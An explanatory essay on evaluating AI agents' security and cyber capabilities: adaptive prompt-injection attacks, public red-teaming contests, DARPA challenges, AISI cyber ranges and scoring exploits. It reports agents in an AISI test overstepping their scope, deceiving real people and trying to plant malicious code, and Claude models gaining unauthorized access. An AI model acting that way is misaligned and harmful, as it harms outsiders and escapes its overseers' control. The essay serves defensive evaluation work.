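Many defenses of AI agents have seemed nearly perfect because their developers tested them only with known attacks. Most research on these defenses concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defenses with attacks designed for each one, and every defense failed.

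In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for 12 defenses against prompt injection and against attempts to get forbidden answers from a model. They used automated search, attackers trained by trial and error, and an online contest with more than 500 people. The original evaluations of most of the defenses found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defense, which had trained the model to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the new ones. Among the detectors that screen a model's input, the most resistant failed 71% of the time.

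Knowing how a defense worked also helped the attacker. Against one defense, automated search succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with full information. On a selected group of tests, the human participants together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This is good evidence that automated search alone misses weaknesses, but it doesn't show that one person is better than the search program, because hundreds of people took part.

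These results refute the claim that the defenses stop determined attackers. They don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had a large computing budget. The researchers also note that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. They used different attacks and tests for different defenses, so the success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defenses.

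An attacker that gets more attempts will succeed more often even without learning anything, so a good test has to separate the effects of repetition and adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) did this in a small experiment. An attacking model that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. It succeeded in none when it had the same limit of 15 attempts but couldn't see that record.

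In the main experiment, three models attacked and defended in 21 scenarios. If testing had stopped after one attempt, attackers would have succeeded in only 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising at the last attempt.

Adaptation doesn't always help this much. *AgentRedBench* (2026) compares one attempt, three repeats of the same attack, and three attempts by an attacker that adapts. When the attacks contained an explicit instruction to the model, adapting was only about 4 percentage points better than repeating, because the instruction helped the repeated attack more than the adaptive one.

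The mix of scenarios in a fixed set can even determine which model looks safer. When Jain and colleagues tested whether a model would give away a password, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. In another scenario, where the attacker faked an official decision, Gemini failed in 47 of 60 and Claude never failed.

### Public red-teaming contests

A red-team evaluation can also be open to anyone. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, argues that such contests are better than fixed tests at showing how defenses will hold up, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target.

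*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for a share of $171,800. More than 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, about 3%, and every model eventually failed on every type of forbidden behavior. The organizers then selected some of the best attacks and ran them again on 19 models. With one attack per behavior, they triggered 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviors, depending on the model. With ten, they triggered nearly all of them on most models.

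A later contest had 13 models and 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers deliberately gave attackers an advantage by letting them see the whole conversation before writing their attack. But in most scenarios, attackers had to make the model both act harmfully and hide in its final reply that anything had gone wrong.

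The organizers tried to spread the effort evenly. They gave the models false names, which differed for each participant, and the model that appeared first was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Participants could still choose their targets, though, and a few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. (Anthropic proposed the contest and also makes the model with the lowest rate, so it helps that participants couldn't see the models' names.)

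Attackers spread their effort even more unevenly when models join a contest late. Gray Swan, the company that ran both contests, notes that two models joined the 2025 event near the end and faced fewer attempts. One of them drew about 35,000, compared with 76,000 for one of the Llama models. Attackers have less time to break a late model, but they have had weeks of practice, so their success rate against it could be misleadingly low or high.

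Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against the model, an average of roughly 320 per scenario, but they were free to concentrate on the scenarios that looked easiest. Without the number of attempts for each scenario, a reader can't tell whether the model resisted many attacks in those 24 or faced few. The 62 unbroken services in the Cyber Grand Challenge raise the same question.

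### Combining fixed and adaptive attacks

An evaluator should start with a fixed set of attacks and confirm that each one works on the undefended agent. Every defense then faces the same test, so none can score well just because its opponents were weak. The set should stay private, since a developer who has seen the attacks can block them without fixing anything else.

A fixed set of attacks built against weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had worked on Qwen3, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude.

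The second step is to let attackers adapt. They should know how the defense works, see the results of earlier attempts and have enough attempts for the success rate to level off. Several different attackers are better than one. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they had three times as many contests.

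When an attack succeeds, the evaluator should save it and run it several times against every other defense, so that all entrants benefit from what the attackers discovered. But saved attacks are a poor substitute for new ones. Jain and colleagues found that saved attacks worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% on other models.

Evaluators also need to test the attackers, whether they are people or models. They can plant a weakness in one version of the defense without telling the attackers which version has it. If the attackers can't break that version, their failure to break a better one with the same budget is weak evidence that the better one is secure.

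The published result should state how hard the attackers tried:

- the number of attackers, and how skilled they were
- the attempts, time and money they spent on each defense and scenario
- what they knew about the defense
- how the number of successes grew with the number of attempts

Suppose 20 attackers each make 1,000 attempts on a defense over a week, and none gets in. The evaluator has a sample of only 20 attackers for estimating how often another attacker of the same kind would get in within a week, and can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If all 20,000 attempts were independent, the evaluator could also say with the same confidence that fewer than about 0.015% of such attempts succeed. But one person's attempts build on each other, and a good idea in the second week might have made the next hundred succeed.

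Even this limit applies only to attackers like those 20, with the same time and information. Nasr and colleagues argue that such a test can fail to break a defense but cannot prove it robust. Such a failure therefore supports only a narrow claim, such as "20 professional testers who had read the design did not break this defense in a week". Readers can then judge whether the attackers they worry about would be more skilled or more patient.

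## Deciding how realistic the environment should be

Whether a test result carries over to a real company depends on how closely the company's systems resemble the test environment. But making a test more realistic is expensive and creates other problems. Real software crashes for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, and an agent with a real internet connection can harm people outside the test, as agents in a British evaluation tried to do in July 2026.

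### Small programs and real software

The Cyber Grand Challenge used programs written for the contest. They ran on a simplified operating system called DECREE and were so small that the organizers had to pad them to measure a repair's memory use sensibly. Such programs make evaluation easier because their author knows which flaws went in and can generate thousands of tests of normal behavior. But the repairs were useless outside the contest, and the scores couldn't show whether a machine could handle a program of a million lines.

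DARPA's next competition for automatic systems, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom belonged to the winning team, analyze it in *SoK* using the organizers' data. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems combined language models with older tools for finding flaws, and ran without human help.

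The final lasted about 143 hours and used 24 projects, including curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organizers had written in the style of historical ones so that a language model couldn't have memorized the answers. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

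The AIxCC organizers did not make everything realistic. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems could reach the internet during the rounds only for approved language models and the resources they needed to build their software. The *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also lists "phoning home" under its disqualification rules.

Teams didn't attack each other. They earned points for four kinds of submission:

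| Submission | Points | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A repair that removes the flaw and preserves the program's functions |
| Assessment of an alert | 0.5 to 1 | A judgment on whether a code scanner's warning is correct |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A link between submissions that concern the same flaw |

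The weights reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. For the first three kinds, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Teams also lost part of their score on a challenge if too many of their submissions for it were wrong. The loss was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a formula in which a team with accuracy *r* keeps 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴ of its points, so a team with 20% accuracy would lose about 41%. The penalty was mild for most teams, but it moved Theori from second place to third, which halved its prize to $1.5 million.

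In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. For the final, the organizers tested every patch against every team's proofs of vulnerability.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results for the planted flaws:

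| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one team | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

These percentages combine the work of all the teams, so they overstate what one system could do alone. They also don't measure progress over the year very precisely, because the final had different software, different rules and fewer teams. The figures given for the final at the award ceremony were 77% and 61%, according to Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Those figures were based on a count of 70 planted flaws, which the organizers later corrected to 63.

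### When the software is harder than the flaws

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed the systems of both Trail of Bits and Theori. Another team's system stopped permanently when its main computer ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for finding flaws, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted patches, and it finished sixth. Even Team Atlanta's system failed, without any error message, on every challenge from one of the Java projects.

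These crashes are valid evidence against the claim that a system can look after real software unattended, but not against the claim that its language models can find and repair flaws. Zhang and colleagues write that they can't tell from a low score whether a system lacked ability or broke down.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary tools on each of the 63 flaws in a laboratory, without the complications of the competition. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the flaws. Two simple patching agents, given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly repaired 36 between them. The researchers conclude that a system that had reliably applied such tools in the final would have placed in the top three. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the size and quirks of the software.

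The laboratory runs were easier in some ways, because the researchers told the fuzzer which parts of each project to test. But they can still help an evaluator work out whether the environment caused an agent to fail. If a simple tool solves a task in the laboratory and a sophisticated agent fails it in the full environment, the environment is probably the cause. The patching runs cost only about $340 in language model use, though experts also spent two weeks checking the patches by hand. The manual check was necessary because between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic test were wrong.

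### What real flaws add

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. These finds are the best evidence that the systems' abilities carry over to real work, because the contest task was the same as the real one. The Cyber Grand Challenge could not have produced such evidence.

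But nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so the 25 they found could be most of the flaws in those projects or a tiny fraction. The total number of planted flaws is known, but they may be easier to find and repair than real ones. Some of the planted flaws in the final were backdoors marked with the word "flag", and a patch only had to delete them. An evaluator who uses both kinds should report them separately, with a percentage for the planted flaws and a count for the real ones.

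Real flaws also take more work to judge. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes a month in which nine public organizations used AI to scan their own published code. They spent £13,000 on tokens and made 407 findings, or about £32 each, excluding the cost of the staff who had to check them. Some findings were serious and previously unknown, but some of the rest were harmless because the systems had other protections. A count of findings therefore exaggerates the danger unless somebody examines how the whole system works.

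### New scenarios on an old platform

The organizers of iCTF changed the scenario every year. Teams defended a spam museum in 2005, a hillbilly bank in 2006 and a nuclear program's computers in 2013. Vigna and colleagues explain that the rules also changed, but the underlying platform stayed the same. Each new service came with its own checking scripts, so the existing scoring software could run it.

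The main reason to write new services is that players publish solutions after a contest. Vigna and colleagues would reuse old services only where absolute fairness matters little, such as in a company exercise whose instructor can trust people not to look up the answers. Someone testing an AI agent can't rely on that, since the solutions may be in the model's training data.

New scenarios also bring new mistakes. After more than a decade, the iCTF organizers settled on recording each score change as a separate entry with a reason, which makes it easier to find errors and recalculate the results.

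If evaluators change the scenario, a difference in scores between this year's model and last year's could come from the model or the scenario. They can find out which by running at least one older model on the new scenario.

### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when models began to outgrow its ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from a first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so a scorer can give credit for partial progress.

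In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still getting further with larger budgets at 100 million tokens, so it might have done better with more. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

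The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize an agent for actions that would set off alarms. The agent also started with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" that an attacker has already entered.

A second range, Cooling Tower, shows a different problem with long, realistic attacks. It tests attacks on industrial equipment, and Claude Mythos Preview failed it at first. The model got stuck among the ordinary computers and never properly reached the industrial part, so its failure didn't show how well it attacks such equipment. Evaluators who want to test a late stage of an attack should start some runs at that stage.

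### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. On December 1, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results for the hardest range so far.

Zero Energy is the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate Windows systems for office work, administration and research. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves a special computer for administrators and runs software that blocks suspicious programs. The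 agent starts on an attacker's computer without a password for any of these systems. It has to gain control of the research systems and prove it by recovering the flag, a secret derived from the administrator's password.

The Last Ones has a planned route through it, but Zero Energy was deliberately built without one, so an agent had to find weaknesses that nobody had put there.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
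|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Press coverage, such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), emphasized the fastest run, which took about a third as long as the median.

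Having no planned route makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative only because two other models succeeded, which showed that the network had a way in. There was also no planned list of steps to count, so a failed run doesn't show on its own how close the model came to succeeding.

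AISI acknowledges many differences from a real company. It ran the models with their safeguards off. Nobody, human or AI, responded to alerts. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well with the software that simulated the machines. The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. An error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

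Because of the router error, the test didn't show the attack from outside that AISI had intended. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same range, so it likely had the same advantage, and if it did, the advantage was not enough.

It is much harder to say how the models would have fared against a team that responds. Irregular scored evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately from other skills. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 100% to 94% at simulated network attacks and by 100% to 85% at finding and exploiting flaws, but by only 52% to 51% at evasion. These were short, separate challenges, but the results are a good reason not to assume that the 12 successes on an unwatched network would be repeated on a watched one.

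### The price of open internet access

Real attackers can use the internet, and AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times using seven models, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards off. In July 2026, agents in 10 of those runs took actions outside the task's scope that affected real people or organizations, which AISI hadn't expected.

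| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

(The count of nine runs is from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).)

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived real people in the attempt. A project maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI staff discovered it on July 28 and contained it within about an hour.

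The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and AISI identifies several features of its design that contributed:

- The internet connection was open, and no monitoring followed the runs as they happened. General security monitoring raised the alarm.
- The instructions did not forbid agents to use the connection against outsiders or to deceive people.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its scope. Agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake.
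- AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

Open internet access also made the measurements less reliable. One agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent. Resetting the evaluator's machines between runs doesn't remove what an agent has left on the internet.

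Since the incident, AISI has required a specific justification for internet access and started building detailed network controls into its ranges. It is also adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and more checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

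Telling a model that it has no internet access isn't a substitute for such controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told this, but a configuration error had left them online and they gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four because it left out some runs that had also been online. Evaluators should therefore try to connect to the internet from the agent's own machine before each series of runs.

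A simulated internet is safer, and AISI has since used simulations to study the same behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, as it had in the original incident, where they were real. It gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

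These results weaken a common objection to simulated tests, that a model may behave badly only because it recognizes the simulation. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could do the same damage outside the test.

### Judging each departure from reality

No test environment matches reality in every respect, so calling one "realistic" says little. A more useful approach is to list the differences and decide which way each one is likely to push the score. The answers depend on the claim. For Zero Energy, suppose the claim is that a publicly available model could break into a well-run company from outside:

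| Difference from the real setting | Likely effect on the success rate | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alerts | Too high | Add a responder |
| Router error gives access to internal services | Too high | Correct the router |
| One Windows protection is off | Too high | Use machines that support it |
| Recent updates are missing | Too high for a company that updates promptly | Install them |
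| The model's safeguards are off | Too high for a public model | Run the public version |
| No real users or neglected old systems | Probably too low, since both can offer a way in | Add simulated users and an old server |
| No person guides the agent | Too low | Let an expert assist in some runs |
| No cloud services | Unclear | Move part of the network to a cloud provider |

A different claim changes some of the entries. Switching the safeguards off is correct if the question is what someone could do with an unrestricted copy of the model. Access to internal services is realistic if the attacker is a dishonest employee.

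The evaluator can't add up these effects, because nobody knows their sizes. But the list shows which ones could overturn the conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score can't be too low, so only differences that make it too high could undermine the claim that the model can break in. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero can only be too low, so an evaluator would have to test the effects of expert help and a larger budget before calling that model harmless.

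The next step is to change only the most important difference. For Zero Energy, rerunning the model is cheap compared with building the network. At the median cost, 12 more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra with a corrected router would take about $2,000 worth of tokens. But 12 runs can reveal only a large effect. If the model succeeded in all 12 original runs, the drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it succeeded in 7 or fewer of the new ones. With 30 runs of each version, a drop from 30 successes to 24 would be enough.

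The evaluator should also compare how long the runs take and how many tokens they use. A protection might leave the success rate at 100% but double the median time from 15 hours to 30, which would give a real company much longer to notice the attack.

Some differences matter only in combination. Zero Energy's protective software could raise an alert, but better alerts would hardly change the result without anyone to respond. Adding a responder without good alerts might not help much either. If the budget allows, the evaluator should run the environment with neither change, with each alone, and with both.

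### Adding defenders

Active defenders are probably the most important thing missing from these ranges. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy still had no responder. The AI matches in *Cybersecurity AI* included defending agents, but none were run without them for comparison, so the results don't show how many break-ins the defenders prevented.

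An evaluator can start without a defender by checking when alerts fired in completed runs. Suppose an agent reached its goal in all 12 runs but set off a serious alert beforehand in 9 of them. A responder who stopped every attack at the first serious alert would have cut the success rate from 100% to 25%. A real security team would probably have left it somewhere in between.

This estimate assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way if someone had been watching, but in the original runs it had no reason to avoid setting off alerts. Testers should therefore do a second series of runs in which they tell the agent that a serious alert ends the attempt, and enforce that rule. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 12 runs under this rule, many of the earlier alerts were avoidable.

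The third series needs a real responder, either a person or another AI agent. The network also needs simulated users who log in, make mistakes and occasionally set off alerts themselves. Without them, every alert comes from an attack, and the responder will look far better than a team that has to pick one real alert out of hundreds of false ones. As in any test of defense, the evaluator also has to check that the company's services keep working.

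## Stopping entrants from scoring without doing the task

A realistic environment gives entrants more ways to earn points without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Genovese told an audience in 2016 that people can play against the rules of any game that is complex enough. Organizers responded to most of the tricks below by adding a rule, and most of those rules had drawbacks.

### The Superman defense

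DEF CON's organizers use "Superman defense" to mean protecting a flag without repairing the service. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2018) lists two ways to do this: blocking the opponents' network addresses and making the flag impossible to read. The checker must still be able to use the service, so the team has to tell the checker apart from everyone else.

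In 2002, the organizers hid the source address of all traffic so that players couldn't block opponents with a simple firewall rule. Players then looked for other ways to recognize the checker's traffic. Every network packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router, so packets from a checker at an unusual distance arrive with an unusual count. Players already knew this trick by 2005, according to *defcon 13 patch round-up* (Cook, 2005). Cook had written a filter based on how long a connection had been open, because the checker usually connected only briefly.

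Web requests reveal even more about the program that sent them, since programs differ in which headers they send and in what order. *Preventing Traffic Fingerprinting in Attack/Defense Capture the Flag Competitions* (Dreissig and Ruderich) describes how FAUST CTF removes these clues. A relay intercepts every connection and forwards it with only a limited set of headers. The drawbacks are that the whole game depends on the relay and that services presumably can't use any other headers.

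Even if the sender is hidden, a team that knows which string is the flag can search its outgoing traffic for that string. In iCTF, the checker therefore stores several strings that look like flags, only one of which counts at any time, and reads them back after random delays. Vigna and colleagues had to make sure the checker finished storing each flag before trying to read it, because otherwise a working service would have looked broken.

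Disguised checks also make honest mistakes harder to find. In 2002, Cowan's team was moving the services to its own server without knowing which ones the organizers required. The team couldn't tell the score server's requests from attacks, and the score server stopped at the first request that failed. Late on the first night, the team gave up and started the organizers' vulnerable system instead. The score server then completed a visit, which showed the team all ten steps that its own server had to support.

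The other answer was to limit what teams could do on their machines. DEF CON's organizers took away administrator rights in 2013, restricted the requests a service could make to the operating system in 2015, and ran every service in a limited emulator in 2017. In 2018, the Order of the Overflow took over the machines completely. Teams submitted patches, and the organizers installed only those that passed functional tests. For most services, they also limited which files a team could change and by how many bytes. These limits make it hard to add a broad filter, but they can also rule out a good repair that needs more code.

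A team could exploit the new system by submitting a patch that passed the tests and then brought down the team's own service, because teams no longer lost points for downtime and nobody can steal a flag from a service that is down. The organizers, Order of the Overflow, threatened disqualification for such patches in the rules published in *DEF CON CTF 2020 was held Friday, August 7th through Sunday 9th* (2020), and promised to check patches by hand after installing them.

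Checking by hand led to a mistake in 2020, when one service had a rule against patches that were deliberately hard to read. After a complaint and a superficial look, the organizers cut off a team called Tea Deliverers for about six minutes, roughly one round. The team's file had only been compressed with a common tool, and the organizers had meanwhile decided to allow such compression. The organizers, Order of the Overflow, admit in their *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* that they should have asked the team first.

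Some filters take some knowledge of attacks to write, so they are not Superman defenses. A filter that recognizes the checker, by contrast, works just as well for a team that has never looked at the service. *Re* (Brown, 2008), a mailing-list post about that year's DEF CON contest, recommends a filter of the first kind, which blocks requests that contain a telltale run of do-nothing instructions. In 2017, one DEF CON service had to run code that its users sent. Defenders wrote filters to recognize harmful code, and attackers rewrote their code to get past them.

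A defending AI agent might easily recognize the checker if the checker is a simple script and the attackers are language models. *Don't Block — Bifurcate*, a 2026 DEF CON poster by Fetahaj, Shala and Rexha, proposes using such differences to show automated visitors different content from what humans see at the same web address. An evaluator can test for this by also sending the checker's legitimate requests from the attackers' machines. If the service answers the checker but refuses the same request from an attacker's machine, the agent has probably blocked the sender instead of repairing the flaw.

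### Flooding and quotas

A team can also flood a rival's service with traffic until it stops, which requires no understanding of the service. The 2002 DEF CON organizers charged teams for the traffic they sent, to discourage both floods and indiscriminate scanning. The charge changed who won:

| Final place | Points before the penalty | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64 | 9.6 | 54.4 |
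| 2nd (Cowan's team) | 55 | 3.9 | 51.1 |
| 3rd | 90 | 42.8 | 48.2 |
| 7th | 30 | 52.7 | −22.7 |

The third-placed team had earned 40% more points than the winner. It deserved to lose if its traffic was lazy scanning rather than vigorous attack, but the amount of traffic doesn't distinguish the two.

The charge also did little against attacks that need hardly any traffic. Attackers uploaded a short script to Cowan's server that kept copying itself until it used up all the memory. The team could regain control only by cutting the power, which led to a long disk check and more downtime.

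The Cyber Grand Challenge used a quota instead. In each round, a machine could launch up to ten attacks at each service of each opponent. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013, updated until the 2016 final) limits each attack to 15 seconds. A quota is easy to enforce, but it also holds back real attacks that are unreliable. An attack that works once in 50 tries would have had only an 18% chance of succeeding in a round (1 − 0.98¹⁰), although a patient attacker outside the contest would eventually get in.

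In 2020, the Order of the Overflow avoided limiting connections for most services by running a separate copy of the service for each pair of teams, so 16 teams needed 256 copies. A team that flooded another blocked only its own route to the flag. This approach takes more computing and doesn't work for services where teams have to interact.

Another service that year gave teams a reason to crash their rivals' copies of it. If a team's copy failed a functional check, the organizers revealed its flag to everyone. Crashing a copy on purpose was against the rules, but crashing it by accident while developing an attack was allowed. The Order of the Overflow concedes that it never made this distinction clear to all the teams. The top two teams finished with 970 and 968 points, so a few disputed flags could have changed who won.

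### Slowing a rival's other services

One finalist in the Cyber Grand Challenge did more damage than the quota was meant to allow. After its attacks captured the secret and scored, they started an endless loop in the compromised service. The loop took processor time from the other services on the victim's machine, which could then lose availability points. The victim would have had trouble finding the cause, because nobody had broken into the services that lost points.

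Price and colleagues didn't analyze whether the trick lowered anyone's score. It could have, since at least two finalists had badly slowed their own services by installing faulty repairs. DARPA's rules stopped a service after 15 seconds. Even if that limit applied to a hijacked service, ten attacks could have kept a processor core busy for 150 seconds of a round that lasted at least 240.

Separating the services would have prevented this but made the contest less realistic. Six weeks before the final, a team reported that its own filtering rules had overloaded its network filter and slowed every service on its machine, and it asked for a separate filter for each service. DARPA refused because real defenders also have to share limited resources and it had promised not to change the rules late. This was reasonable for a contest about defending a whole machine. But in a test of how well a model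 repairs programs, the score for one repair shouldn't depend on what happens to another program.

### Guesses that cost nothing

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, one team's machine guessed at the secret whenever it had no better attack, because failed attacks carried no penalty. The secret was short enough for this to work occasionally. Any four consecutive bytes from a 4,096-byte page of random data counted, so a random guess had roughly a one in a million chance (4,093 / 2³²). With up to 30 services on each of six opponents, a machine that used its full quota for 96 rounds could have made about 173,000 guesses, with about a 15% chance of at least one success.

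A correct guess earned the attacker at most a third of a point, and this team may have lost more by guessing than it gained. At least twice, its machine replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring.

Longer flags solve the problem almost for free. In the 2026 contest run by CyberChallenge.IT, an Italian training program, each flag had 31 random capital letters and digits, according to Kosovo Team 4 (2026). That allows about 10⁴⁸ different flags, so guessing is hopeless and the organizers don't need to penalize it. (A longer secret would have had a small cost in the Cyber Grand Challenge, because some real flaws leak only a few bytes.)

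Some answers have to be short, such as whether a program contains a flaw. A penalty for wrong answers can make random guesses score zero on average. If there are *k* equally likely answers and a correct one earns 1 point, the penalty should be 1 / (*k* − 1), which is 1 point for a yes-or-no question and a third of a point for a question with four choices.

The penalty for wrong answers also affects honest entrants. An agent that is 60% sure of a yes-or-no answer gains 0.2 points on average by giving it (0.6 − 0.4) and nothing by staying silent. Two agents with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores because one is more cautious. The instructions should state the penalty so that agents can at least take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

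### Decoys, back doors and copied work

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, every team received a copy of its opponents' replacement programs and could search them for flaws, so one team added a fake flaw to most of its programs. The flaw was easy to find and exploit in the environments people commonly use to analyze programs, but on the final's hardware, one instruction behaved differently and the program never reached the flawed code. Several opponents wasted attacks on it.

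The organizers don't treat the decoy as cheating, and Price and colleagues call it an effective countermeasure. Companies use decoys too. But a decoy works by distracting attackers, so a program with a decoy and an unrepaired flaw can look as secure as a repaired one. Testers can distinguish the two with reference attacks, which target the real flaw directly.

Several teams also hid back doors in their replacement programs. If a rival copied a repair instead of writing its own, the back door would let the original team in. No finalist reused a rival's program that contained a back door. The risk may have deterred them, or they may not have been interested in copying.

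DEF CON's human teams could see one another's patches in 2016 and 2017. Genovese recalls a player who asked why his team was losing points on a service while using the same programs as the winning team. A back door would explain this, but so would an ordinary flaw the winners had missed. Sharing the programs also greatly increased the amount of code teams had to analyze.

Players can also copy attacks they find in recorded traffic. Before it took over the contest, the Order of the Overflow planned to give each team a slightly different version of a service, so that teams would have to adapt any attack they copied. But with 15 teams, the organizers might have to write 15 attacks to confirm that every version was vulnerable, and one version could still be easier to break than the others.

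In 2020, the organizers let attackers hide their traffic from the victim, but a flag stolen this way was worth half as much. Defenders couldn't learn about a flaw from these hidden attacks. If a flaw was hard to find but easy to exploit, the team that found it could keep scoring against everyone. To limit this, they closed a service once any team had stolen 600 flags from it. A team that broke into all 15 opponents every round would reach the limit in 40 rounds, or about four hours. Several services closed before teams had explored them fully.

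### Fake teams

The Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier took place online and was open to many entrants, so one group could have registered several teams. Before the event, DARPA worked out how such a group might cheat:

| Scheme | Rule against it | What the rule cost |
|---|---|---|
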